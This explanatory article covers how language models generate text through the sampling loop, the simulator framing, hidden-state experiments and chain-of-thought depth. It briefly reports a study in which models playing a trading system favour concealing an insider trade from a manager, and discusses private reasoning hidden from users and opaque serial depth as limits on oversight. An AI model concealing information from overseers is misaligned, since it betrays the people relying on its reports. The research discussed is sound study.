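# The sampling loop in language models: how repeated next-token prediction produces text

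## What happens between a prompt and a finished text?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and returns a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. A separate, much simpler program picks one of these candidates, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats these steps until some rule ends the process. This sampling loop, which the technical literature calls autoregressive generation or decoding, produces every answer from a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude.

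The idea of generating text by repeated sampling is older than neural language models. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, trace it to the mathematician Claude Shannon in 1948 and the psychologists George Miller and Jennifer Selfridge in 1950. The main change since then is that models estimate the probabilities more accurately.

A language model's network predicts one token per run, so a long answer takes thousands of runs. Every run after the first reads text that earlier runs helped to produce. Saying that a model "only predicts the next token" therefore describes a single run correctly, but leaves out the effect of repetition. How large that effect is depends on the details of the loop, which are few enough to set out in full.

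### One turn of the loop

Before the network processes a prompt, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its index number. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early research on generated text, has a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens, according to lecture slides by Aaron Mueller. In English, most tokens are whole words. Words in other languages are split more often. Jurafsky and Martin, for example, count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words.

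The network then turns each index into a list of numbers and passes these lists through its layers. One such run, from a text to a probability for every possible next token, is called a forward pass, and all the text the network reads in it, whoever wrote it, is the context. The layers produce a score for each token in the vocabulary. Sebastian Raschka, who writes tutorials on language models, notes that the network produces a full set of scores at every position in the text, one for what might follow the first token, one for what might follow the first two, and so on. The loop uses only the last set.

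A function called the softmax converts the scores $z_i$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The number $T$ is a setting called temperature; at $T = 1$ it has no effect. A token is chosen on the basis of these probabilities, joins the end of the context, and the next turn begins. In pseudocode:

```
context = tokens of the prompt
repeat
    scores        = network(context)         # one forward pass
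    probabilities = softmax(scores / T)
    next          = choose(probabilities)    # chance can enter here
    context       = context + next
until next is the end marker, or a length limit is reached
```

The end marker is an ordinary vocabulary entry that gets a score at every step, so the network's probabilities help determine how long the text becomes. An application can add its own stopping rules, such as a maximum number of tokens. The whole text the loop produces from one prompt is called a rollout. If the prompt has 20 tokens and the answer has 200, by the end about nine tenths of the network's input is its own earlier output.

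### Choosing the token

Suppose the context is "The door was" and only three tokens have any probability worth counting: "locked" with 0.6, "open" with 0.3 and "painted" with 0.1. (The figures are invented.)

Greedy choice always takes the most probable token, here "locked". It involves no chance, so the same network with the same context gives the same text every time. Jurafsky and Martin report that practitioners seldom use it with large models, because the text is generic and often repetitive. An alternative is to draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, so that "locked" has a 60% chance of being chosen and "painted" a 10% chance.

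Temperature lies between these two. Dividing every score by 0.5 doubles it, and doubling a score squares its exponential, so a temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. The squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, their sum is 0.46, and the new probabilities are about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The order of the candidates stays the same, but "locked" is now four times as likely as "open" instead of twice. A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. At 2, the original three become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. A temperature of exactly 0 would mean dividing by zero, and Raschka notes that many systems treat it as a request for greedy choice.

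Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, removes some candidates altogether. It sorts the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, rescales those probabilities to sum to 1, and draws from the group. With $p = 0.75$, the example keeps "locked" and "open", with rescaled probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33, and "painted" becomes impossible. Temperature can change which tokens are kept. If the program applies temperature 0.5 first, "locked" has a probability of 0.78, which is above $p$ on its own, so it is the only token kept and the result is the same as greedy choice.

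Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, introduced top-p sampling to address a fault in plain random sampling. The softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, as *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) explains, so tens of thousands of tokens that make no sense in the context each keep a small probability. If 49,000 such tokens had one chance in a million each, the chance of drawing one of them would be almost 5 per cent at every step, and a passage of 200 tokens would contain about ten. A slide in the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* exaggerates the result by having plain sampling continue "The city of Paris is" with "accordion Tuesday gravel". Real output can show a milder form of the same fault. Given a news item about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 Large went on to describe cattle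 called "Bolivian Cavalleros" who say "Lunch, marge".

To measure the fault, Holtzman and colleagues generated 5,000 passages and compared the probability the network assigned to them with the probability it assigned to human writing. Plain sampling produced text that was less probable than human writing, while methods that search for high probability produced text that was more probable. Top-p came closest to the human figure. That match is limited evidence, since one can tune $p$ to produce it, but a separate test that combined human ratings with a measure of diversity also favoured top-p. The experiments used a network of 762 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards, and a network that assigns less probability to nonsense has less to gain from top-p.

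Top-k sampling, an older method, keeps a fixed number of candidates, but no single number suits both a context with one sensible continuation and a context with hundreds. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) helps explain why discarding unlikely tokens works. It proves that discarding every token below a suitable probability threshold can guarantee that each remaining token could occur in the true distribution of text. However, this may also discard rare words that a person might well have written.

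Users do not always control these settings. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Claude 5 Sonnet ignores any temperature, top-p or top-k value in a request. The system must still pick a token at each step, but the user cannot control how it does so.

### Two draws, two texts

The loop only appends tokens, so an early draw affects everything after it. Here are two continuations of "The door was", again with invented figures. The network assigns each token's probability given all the tokens above it in the same column.

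| Step | Text A | Probability | Text B | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | locked | 0.6 | open | 0.3 |
| 2 | so | 0.3 | and | 0.7 |
| 3 | she | 0.5 | she | 0.5 |
| 4 | knocked | 0.4 | entered | 0.4 |
| Whole continuation | | 0.036 | | 0.042 |

Both texts add the same word with the same probability at step 3, but they diverge at step 4 because the network's predictions depend on the whole context, and only one context includes a locked door. A random draw between two adjectives, not a plan made at step 1, determined whether the woman knocks or walks in.

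The bottom row comes from the chain rule of probability, by which the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

For a continuation, the product starts at the first token after the prompt.

Suppose every token in Text A was the most probable one at its step. Greedy choice would then produce Text A, even though Text B is more probable overall. "Locked" is more probable than "open", but the text after "locked" is less predictable, and greedy choice does not take later tokens into account. Beam search partly solves this problem by extending several partial texts in parallel and keeping the most probable ones. It works well in translation, where the source text narrows the options, but poorly for open-ended writing.

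The example also shows that the probability a network assigns to a text can differ from how often the loop produces that text. The network gives Text A a probability of 0.036. With plain random drawing at temperature 1, the loop produces Text A in 3.6 per cent of runs. With greedy choice and the same weights, it produces Text A in every run. What a model "would write" therefore always depends on both the network and the rule for choosing tokens.

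### Training without sampling

The network learns its probabilities during pre-training, which doesn't use the sampling loop. Instead, the network predicts each next token in an enormous body of existing text. Suppose that text contains "The door was open and she entered". Given "The door was", the network assigns "open" a probability of 0.3. The training program computes a penalty, called the loss, equal to the negative logarithm of that probability, here about 1.2, and adjusts the network's weights so that "open" would get a slightly higher probability next time. It then moves on to the context "The door was open", even though the network gave "locked" the highest probability. Jurafsky and Martin use the term "teacher forcing" for this practice of basing every prediction on the true preceding tokens rather than the network's own predictions.

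The losses on the four tokens of Text B add up to about 3.17, the negative logarithm of 0.042. Because of the chain rule, training on single tokens amounts to making whole human texts more probable. Pre-training never scores text that the network has generated.

Training this way is practical because the whole text is already available, so a single forward pass yields a loss at every position, using all the sets of scores that the sampling loop ignores. Generation has to proceed one token at a time, since token 51 cannot be computed until token 50 exists. This training method also creates a mismatch between the text the network learns from and the text it later has to continue. Researchers call any resulting harm exposure bias.

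### From base model to assistant

A base model is a network that has only been through pre-training. It continues whatever text it is given, including requests. When researchers asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it continued with another request: "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." That is a reasonable prediction if the prompt is part of a list of exercises, but it is useless as an answer.

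Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into three stages. In instruction tuning, the network still predicts tokens under teacher forcing, but the texts are now instructions paired with good responses, and only the response counts towards the loss. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, often generated by a model, and raises the probability of the response that human or automatic judges preferred. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model generates solutions to problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics, and correct solutions earn a reward. The sampling loop therefore enters training after most of the network's learning is over.

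A chat program runs the same loop on a conversation written out as one long text, with special marker tokens to show where each speaker's turn begins. The text starts with the system prompt, an instruction from the developer that the user usually does not see. Claude's system prompt is thousands of tokens long. The user's message comes next, followed by a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The loop continues the text from there until it samples the end marker. When the user replies, the program appends the reply and starts the loop again.

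Tools work the same way. In one example that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, the task is to find out which device other than the Apple Remote can control a certain piece of software. The model generates the text "Search[Apple Remote]". An ordinary program recognises the pattern, runs the search, adds the result to the context and restarts the loop. The model then generates a second search, which finds nothing, and then a third. By then the context contains text from the developer, the user, the search engine and the model. The network processes all of it as one sequence of tokens, in which only the markers and the wording distinguish the sources.

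### What one step passes to the next

The loop needs to carry forward only that sequence of tokens. The weights stay fixed during generation. Once "painted" is in the context, nothing marks that it was sampled or that it had a one-in-ten chance.

Real systems also store intermediate results for speed. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value, which it uses when processing later tokens. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains that each new step needs the keys and values of all the tokens so far, and earlier steps have already computed all but the newest, so storing them avoids recomputing them. *vToken* (2026) puts the size of this store, called the KV cache, at about 0.8 megabytes per token for a model with 13 billion parameters, which comes to more than 25 gigabytes for a context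 of 32,000 tokens.

The cache holds no information beyond what the tokens and the weights determine. A token's key and value depend on that token and the ones before it, and later tokens do not change them, as *Lexico* (2024) notes. An operator could delete the cache after every step, rerun the network over the whole text and get the same numbers, apart from rounding. Caching therefore does not reduce the model's accuracy, as *Prompt Cache* (2023) states. Because keys and values depend on earlier text, removing a passage from the middle of a conversation invalidates the cache from that point on, according to *Context editing*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation.

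### When the context is full

A network can process only a limited number of tokens at once. GPT-2's limit was 1,024. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists 1 million for the company's recent models and 200,000 for the others. The limit covers input and output together: the system prompt, messages, documents, tool results and the text the model is generating, including any reasoning before its answer.

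The software around the network determines what happens at the context limit. If the input alone is too long, Anthropic's system returns an error. If recent models reach the limit partway through an answer, they stop there. A chat application can instead drop the oldest messages as new ones come in, and a developer can have old tool results removed while keeping the rest of the conversation. Once a passage is removed from the context, it affects the probabilities only through later text it helped to shape.

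The remaining option is to summarise, which Anthropic calls compaction. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a system that has the model summarise the conversation once the input passes a set number of tokens, then replaces the older text with the summary. Operators have a reason to do this well before they run out of room, because Anthropic reports that accuracy and recall get worse as a context grows. But the sampling loop also produces the summary, which can omit or misstate a condition that the user set at the start. If it does, the next forward pass can't correct the error from the original text, which is no longer in the context.

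## Why separate the network, the loop and the character?

People use "the model" to mean the network, the sampling loop that runs it, or the character who seems to be speaking in the resulting text, such as a helpful assistant or the narrator of a story. Much confusion about language models comes from applying a statement that is true of one of these to another. For example, the network keeps nothing from one forward pass to the next, yet a chatbot can use what its user wrote ten minutes ago.

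Most of the vocabulary for distinguishing the network, the loop and the character dates from 2022 and 2023. In a 2022 essay, a writer using the name janus compared a language model to the laws of physics. Those laws determine how matter changes from one moment to the next, and the network similarly supplies the rule for extending any text by one token. Janus called the network a simulator, and the people and things that appear in its texts simulacra (singular: simulacrum). The laws of physics govern every movement of a student's pen during an exam, but a failing grade is evidence about the student's knowledge, not about those laws. Janus thought it was likewise a mistake to infer from one bad answer that the network lacks some piece of knowledge, because a particular character gave that answer and a different prompt might have produced a character who knew better.

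Nardo (2023), in *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, distinguishes the network from the loop more sharply. "Static GPT" is the function that a single forward pass computes. "Dynamic GPT" is the sampling loop, which Nardo describes as also deleting the oldest token at each step once the context is full. The text in the window is the state of this process, and each step produces a new state. For GPT-3, whose window held 2,048 tokens, Nardo counts roughly $10^{9628}$ possible states. Nardo expects Static and Dynamic GPT to differ in what they can compute and in how likely they are to be agents. Nardo also argues that even a complete understanding of Static GPT would not automatically extend to Dynamic GPT, because simple rules can produce very complex systems.

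Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, were more concerned with the character. They wanted a way to use everyday words such as "believes" and "wants" about a chatbot without implying that the network has a human mind. They proposed that the chatbot plays a role. The prompt describes a character, and the network continues the text as someone fitting that description might. The model resembles an improviser who has not settled who the character is, rather than an actor who has studied a part. At any point many characters fit the text so far, and each new line rules some of them out. Shanahan and colleagues call this a "superposition" of simulacra, meaning a probability distribution over possible characters.

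The word "simulator" refers to the network alone in janus's usage, but Shanahan and colleagues use it for the network together with the sampling and the user interface.

### A game of twenty questions

The best-known illustration, from Shanahan and colleagues, uses the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Suppose a person asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, and the chatbot replies that it has one in mind. Its answers establish that the object is man-made, fits in a pocket and belongs in a kitchen. The person gives up, and the chatbot says it was a teaspoon. The person then regenerates that reply, and this time the chatbot says it was a bottle opener. (The objects in this example are invented.) Both objects fit the earlier answers, but a player who had chosen an object at the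 start would have named the same one both times.

The character claims to have an object in mind, and that claim is part of the conversation's story, just as a character in a novel can have a secret that the novelist hasn't worked out yet. The network assigns probabilities to "yes" and "no" after each question and, at the end, to many different objects. Its probabilities may favour teaspoons from the start, but they depend only on the weights and the text, so they are the same in every replay. The loop first selects a single object when it draws the tokens of the final answer. After that, the object is in the context, and the character will usually stick to it.

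Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that the network's internal state before the final question cannot hold a hidden choice that differs between runs. The weights and the tokens so far determine that state, so two games with the same text up to the final question have the same state. Any difference between their answers must arise afterwards, when the loop picks tokens.

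Shkolnikov gave two models with public weights, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When asked later which option they had chosen, the models spread their answers across the ten. When the context stated that the secret choice was number 8, they gave that option about 99.9 per cent of their probability. Shkolnikov also let the loop sample a choice and put the result into the context, and the models later preferred that choice in about 99 per cent of cases. Both models can keep to a secret choice once it is in the text. The study is a preprint by a single independent researcher, but the argument about identical states follows from how the loop works and does not depend on these measurements.

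In *Demystifying the oracle*, Tufino (2026) describes a classroom exercise that makes the branching visible, a web version of the game in which physics students can return to an earlier question and ask it again. In one game with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the object was man-made and "relatively small", and the questions led to a lamp. Tufino then went back and repeated the question about size 16 times with the same history. The answer was "yes" 14 times and "no" twice. When the game continued from a "no", the object turned out to transport people and have four wheels, and the game ended at a car. The varying answers alone prove little, since a player with a lamp in mind might hesitate over whether it counts as small, but that player would not end up with a car. Teachers who tried the exercise kept asking how the model picks an object at the beginning.

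Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, found a way to test for a hidden choice without asking for it directly. The model has supposedly thought of a number from 1 to 10. In separate conversations, the researchers ask "Is it 1?", "Is it 2?" and so on. Whatever number $x$ an honest player has chosen, exactly one of the ten questions deserves a "yes". The probabilities of a "yes" must therefore add up to 1, even if the player likes some numbers better than others:

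$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid \text{asked about } i) = \sum_{x=1}^{10} P(x) = 1$$

The researchers asked 17 models, released in 2024 and 2025, each question 200 times. Seven models had a sum of zero, meaning they denied every number. Each denial makes sense on its own, since any single guess is probably wrong, but together the denials leave no number the model could have chosen. One version of GPT-4o scored 1.085 with ten numbers, close to the correct total. This looks like a coincidence, because it scored 2.18 with three numbers and 0.08 with twenty.

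Their longer game gives weaker evidence. A model had to choose one of 60 objects and answer up to 250 comparison questions, such as whether the object was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o finished 13.5 per cent of games without contradicting itself. Huang and colleagues attribute the contradictions mainly to the lack of a stable hidden object. But when they named the object in every question and supplied the correct rankings, the figure rose only to 27.5 per cent. Most of the contradictions must have had some other cause, perhaps mistakes in comparing the objects.

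Consistent answers also don't prove that a model made a choice. In the twenty-questions task of *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), a set of tests for conversational reasoning, the model loses if one of its answers contradicts the earlier ones, but a model that never picks a word can still win by answering consistently.

### Notes the other player cannot see

Shanahan and colleagues mention in a footnote that a chatbot could easily overcome this shortcoming by recording an object in a monologue hidden from the user. Many current models write reasoning before they reply. If that reasoning includes the word "teaspoon" and stays in the context, regenerating the last answer should give a teaspoon every time. The network is the same, but the loop now works on a text that the other player can't fully see.

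Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, using a game in which the host picks a word and the player guesses its letters. Suppose the letters so far fit both "table" and "cable", and the player guesses T. The host must say yes if the word is "table" and no if it is "cable". A system that reads only the public conversation has the same text in both cases, so it is equally likely to say yes in both. The researchers conclude that such a system cannot guarantee answers that match the secret word while the conversation still leaves more than one word possible. Their proof assumes that either word could have been the secret, so it does not cover a network whose weights lead it to "table" in every game, which would need no private record.

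They stopped each game after four turns and copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch, they asked the host to reveal the word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate. The five candidates included the revealed word. The host passed if it confirmed the revealed word and rejected the other four, without having given the word away earlier. The results below are for 50 games per setting.

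| Model | Public conversation only | All hidden reasoning kept | Short private notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 100% |

The notes in the last column were usually under 100 tokens long, and the software had the model rewrite them in full at each update. Without a private record, GPT-OSS 120B often confirmed several words in the same game. Private text was less effective in a second task, in which the model played a patient with a hidden illness for a medical student to diagnose. In that task, models that kept all their reasoning gave consistent answers in only 16 to 82 per cent of conversations, depending on the model.

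Hidden reasoning makes a difference only if the software keeps it. Baldelli and colleagues, citing documentation from late 2025, report that standard chat interfaces discarded it between turns. A model could then choose a word in its hidden reasoning and lose that word before the first guess. Missing reasoning may also explain why the reasoning models tested by Huang and colleagues did little better than the others. In their test, the model's claim to have thought of a number is a fixed sentence with no reasoning attached, so the model cannot reason until it is answering a question about a number it never recorded.

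*Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It* (2025) uses a similar example, rock-paper-scissors, to define a "thought" as hidden information that influences a model's output and that the observable input does not determine. By this definition, a chatbot can carry thoughts from one turn to the next only if it keeps hidden text, such as its reasoning. An operator could print out the tokens that hold these thoughts.

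### Three claims about "the model"

"It has no memory" is true of the network in the sense that a conversation leaves no trace in the weights, although the weights hold a great deal absorbed in training. The claim is false of the loop, because the context is an exact but limited memory. The state of GPT-3's loop, which was all that distinguished one moment of a conversation from another, would have fitted into about four kilobytes. The character's memory is less reliable. A character can recall what the text records, but it can also recall things that never happened, such as having had a teaspoon in mind. In Shkolnikov's experiments, the models also gave reasons for choices that the loop had made by chance, and the reasons fitted whichever choice had come up.

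The claim "It has no goals" is harder to settle. Janus applied it to networks trained only to predict text. Such a network will continue the speech of a villain or of the detective pursuing him, and nothing in its training gives it a preference for who wins. Both characters have goals in the ordinary sense, since a reader who knows what the villain wants can predict what he will do next. Shanahan and colleagues likewise say that the simulator has no goals but that a simulacrum can appear to have them. They concede that the difference between playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot" once the system can send emails.

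But their account is mainly about base models. Post-training can reward a network for the results of its rollouts, which might give it lasting tendencies that don't come from any prompt. Whether the looped system as a whole can count as an agent is a further question.

A goal written into the prompt does not fully explain a character's behaviour. Shkolnikov gave the models the part of Alpha, a trading system that has profited from inside information and must report to its manager. On positively worded questions, telling Gemma that Alpha's objective was to maximise returns increased its preference for hiding the source of the trade by 12 percentage points when hiding it protected the profit, and by 3 points when hiding it forfeited the profit. A character pursuing returns should have become more open in the second case. Perhaps the instruction evoked a type of person, the secretive trader,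 as well as an objective. Shkolnikov treats the comparison as exploratory, because the models fell short of the standard on checks of whether they had registered the payoffs.

The claim that the network never affects its input is true of a single forward pass, which cannot alter the text it reads. It is also true of pre-training, which never uses the network's own output, and janus based an argument about the network's incentives on this fact. In the loop, the claim becomes false as soon as the first sampled token joins the context. Sampled tokens can also affect later input through other people, as in Tufino's game, where a single sampled "no" changed the questions the human player asked next, and those questions became input too.

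### Predictor or simulator?

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) objects to describing the network as imitating or simulating people, arguing that predicting a text can be much harder than producing it. Suppose a web page lists the product of two large prime numbers, followed by the primes. Its author only had to multiply, but a network that predicts the page has to factorise the product. Someone who makes up nonsense words can write anything, but a predictor needs a remarkably accurate model of that person to give the right word a 20 per cent chance. A writer may have spent hours on a passage that the network has to predict in only as many sequential steps as its layers allow.

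Yudkowsky concludes that training keeps rewarding improvement after a network reaches human ability, and that there is little reason to expect the network to think as humans do. He compares the network to an actress who knows a man well enough to predict his mistakes. She makes those mistakes when she plays him, but that does not mean she is equally prone to error.

A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objects that the argument is about the training task, while the title is a claim about what the trained networks are. The objection is fair, because a task does not dictate how a network learns to perform it. The argument also supports separating the network from the character. Its actress example, like janus's exam example, illustrates why a network's abilities should not be judged by the limits of a character. The remaining disagreement is about whether running a good predictor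 in a loop amounts to simulating whatever produced the training text.

A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length. The common SHA-256 function gives 64 characters, each one of 16 symbols. Computing the string takes a fraction of a second, but no known method can feasibly recover an unpredictable text from its hash. Yudkowsky gives pages that print a hash followed by the original text as an example of something hard to predict. A participant in the debate that followed asked what a rollout of such a page would look like.

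At the start of the hash, the network has no information about the text that will follow, so its best prediction gives each symbol a probability of 1/16. It then cannot decode the hash, so it predicts the text as ordinary English. The loop therefore prints 64 random symbols followed by an unrelated sentence. Every prediction was as good as feasible computation allows, yet the result is unlike any page in the training data, where the hash always matches the text. The chance that the generated hash matches its sentence is about one in $2^{256}$.

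A program designed to produce realistic pages would have no difficulty. It would choose a sentence, compute the hash, and print the hash before the sentence. Pre-training discourages a network from doing this internally. Suppose the network settled on a sentence of its own and gave the first symbol of that sentence's hash a probability of 0.99, dividing the rest equally among the other 15. The real page contains a different sentence, so the favoured symbol is correct only one time in 16. The expected loss is

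$$\tfrac{1}{16}(-\ln 0.99) + \tfrac{15}{16}\left(-\ln \tfrac{0.01}{15}\right) \approx 6.9,$$

compared with $\ln 16 \approx 2.8$ for spreading the probability evenly. Training favours the network that keeps its options open, even though an early choice would make the rollout more coherent.

In twenty questions, too, the answers come first and the object comes last. The game still works because it is easy to find an object that fits twenty answers, whereas finding a text that fits a given hash is infeasible. Other kinds of writing presumably fall between these two in difficulty. In a detective story, for example, the loop may have to produce a culprit who fits the clues already on the page, whereas a human author may know the culprit before planting the first clue.

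In the hash case, a network could in principle improve its predictions by hashing likely candidates if the hidden texts are easy to guess, such as common passwords. For unpredictable texts, the improvement would be too small to affect what the network learns. A model that can reason in private and run code could also choose the sentence first and then compute its hash with a program. The incoherence therefore depends on the model printing the tokens in page order without writing anything privately first.

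Others object to the word "simulation" because it suggests that the model is working out events in one definite world, when the network's probabilities reflect all the situations that could have led to the text so far. Defenders of the simulator account reply that they always meant the latter, and Shanahan and colleagues use the word "superposition" for the same idea. On this point the two sides disagree about wording, not about what the system does.

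### Does the loop need a vocabulary of its own?

A more basic complaint is that these distinctions add little to the statement that the model predicts which token would come next in the training data. Critics say it is more useful to think about what the data contain than to talk of simulators and simulacra. Supporters answer that the newer terms corrected specific mistakes. Many people who thought about advanced AI had expected a system with a single goal, and looked for one in GPT-3. Others dismissed language models as "stochastic parrots", systems that recombine phrases without understanding. The simulator account explains how training on many authors could produce a network that behaves like a different agent in each context. A sceptic can correctly reply that careful thought about next-token prediction leads to the same conclusion, but many people did not reach it that way.

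Nardo defends studying the loop with a comparison to Stockfish, a chess program. The processor determines everything Stockfish does, but studying the processor may not be the best way to predict Stockfish's next move. Similarly, the network determines the probabilities at every step of a rollout, but the rollout may have regularities that are easier to find by studying texts as they develop.

The comparison with Stockfish running on a processor is imperfect. The processor contains nothing about chess and could equally run a spreadsheet, whereas a language model's network contains almost everything that makes its output intelligent, and the loop around it is a few lines of code. Programmers also wrote Stockfish in terms of moves and positions, so a useful description at that level was bound to exist. Nobody designed generated text to obey laws of its own, so we need experiments to find out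 whether it does.

The Hangman results are one reason to think it is useful to study more than the network. GPT-OSS 120B failed most games without private notes and passed nearly all of them with notes, although its weights were the same. A researcher who examined only the network would have found no difference between the two systems.

Separating the levels also helps trace a false statement to its cause. Shkolnikov showed models an equipment log with seven warnings and asked whether it recorded more than five. On such questions, the loop sometimes returned the false answer although the network gave the true one a higher probability. The sampling settings allowed the false answer in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, and in those cases about one in five sampled replies was false. Someone who read only the replies might suspect the character of lying, even though stricter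 sampling would have removed the error.

Shanahan and colleagues describe a different source of falsehood, outdated training data. A network whose training ended before the 2022 football World Cup may produce an assistant who confidently names France, the 2018 winners, as the reigning champions. Stricter sampling would not help, because the network gives the false answer the highest probability. Adding a recent news report to the context would probably help.

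## What can many passes compute that one cannot?

A transformer with 60 layers puts every text through 60 layers, whether it is a short question or a whole novel. The layers run one after another, each working on the results of the layer below, but each layer handles all positions in the text in parallel. A longer text therefore requires more computation but does not give the network more sequential steps.

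Storing keys and values from earlier tokens does not change this. At each position, a layer can use only what the layer below computed there and at earlier positions, so a result moves up a layer each time it passes to a later position. In a 60-layer model, it reaches the top after at most 60 moves. Only the sampling loop can return it to the first layer, as a token in the input to the next pass. The part of the result that the token expresses then gets another 60 layers of processing.

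Written tokens therefore serve as working memory. One token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry at most about 16 bits of information, but tokens accumulate, and every later pass can read all of them. A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes into this working memory and reads back before it answers.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes "opaque serial depth" as a measure of how much a system can compute in sequence without writing anything down. It is the length of the longest series of dependent computations between one readable point, such as a written token, and the next. In a standard transformer, this depth is proportional to the number of layers, according to *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates an upper bound of 21,235 for Gemma 4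 26B with a text of 256,000 tokens. For DiffusionGemma, a related model that refines its text over 48 rounds, the bound is 608,016 if people cannot interpret what passes between the rounds. Feedback other than written tokens can therefore add depth too.

### Constant depth, growing work

The depth of one pass is O(1), meaning that it stays below a fixed bound however long the input gets, but the amount of work grows with the input. People sometimes say that one pass can compute only "O(1)" functions, which is true only of its depth. In standard attention, each layer compares every token with itself and all earlier ones, which takes about 500,000 comparisons for a text of 1,000 tokens and about 50 million for 10,000. A computation with O(1) work could not read the whole of a long text.

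*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) states that a circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can reproduce a single pass. The depth stays the same however long the text is, and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the text's length. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1 and so makes counting possible. Theorists call the class of problems that such circuits can solve $TC^0$.

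Depth is constant partly because, by convention, a majority gate counts as one step no matter how many inputs it has. If each operation could combine only two numbers, adding 256,000 of them would take 18 rounds. Even then, depth grows far more slowly than length.

### Five cups

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and someone repeatedly swaps two of them.

| Swap | Places exchanged | Order afterwards |
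|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C D E |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 3 | 4 and 5 | B C A E D |
| 4 | 1 and 3 | A C B E D |
| 5 | 2 and 5 | A D B E C |
| 6 | 3 and 4 | A D E B C |

A network that has to name the final order of the cups in one pass can't find it just by counting the swaps. Counting is enough for a coin that someone keeps turning over, because only the number of turns matters. With the cups, the sequence of swaps matters too. Doing swap 2 before swap 1 would have given C A B D E instead of B C A D E. Knowing the number of swaps only narrows the 120 possible orders to 60.

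A better method combines swaps in parallel. Swaps 1 and 2 together move the first cup to third place and the next two cups up by one. The network can work out the joint effect of swaps 3 and 4, and of every later pair, at the same time. It can then combine pairs of pairs, and so on, so that 1,024 swaps take ten rounds. But each round needs the results of the round before. If every round needs at least one layer, a long enough sequence of swaps needs more layers than the network has. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) report a widely held conjecture that no circuit in $TC^0$ can solve this problem for all lengths.

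If the model writes down the order after every swap, each pass needs only the latest order and the next swap. With five cups at one token each, a thousand swaps take about 5,000 tokens and as many passes, but no single pass needs more layers than it would for a short series.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers on a closely related problem. Each input was a series of rearrangements of five objects, each equivalent to an even number of swaps, which leaves 60 possible orders and makes counting useless. Without a chain of thought, two-layer networks could follow about 8 rearrangements, four-layer networks about 30, and eight-layer networks about 110. Each doubling of the layers nearly quadrupled the number of rearrangements the networks could follow, although the longest inputs had only 128, which may have held down the last figure.

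Networks that wrote down the running result after every rearrangement gave the right answer at every length tested. When He and colleagues replaced the written results with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 per cent, about the same as the 1.7 per cent expected from guessing.

A further experiment is harder to explain by depth. The researchers trained networks to write the result only after every $k$th rearrangement, and none did better than guessing. Yet a four-layer network could follow about 30 rearrangements in one pass when its training supplied the correct result at every position, so it should have been able to combine two or three. Training probably failed to find a solution that the network could have represented. The number of layers limits what a network could compute with ideal weights, and trained networks may compute much less.

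### What the proofs establish

The theoretical results apply to transformers with ideal weights. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how a transformer's abilities depend on the number of tokens it writes before answering, relative to the input's length $n$. The middle column below gives rough figures for an input of 1,000 tokens.

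| Tokens written | For $n = 1{,}000$ | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in $TC^0$ |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | 10 | Little or nothing more |
| Proportional to $n$ | 1,000 | Anything a finite automaton can do |
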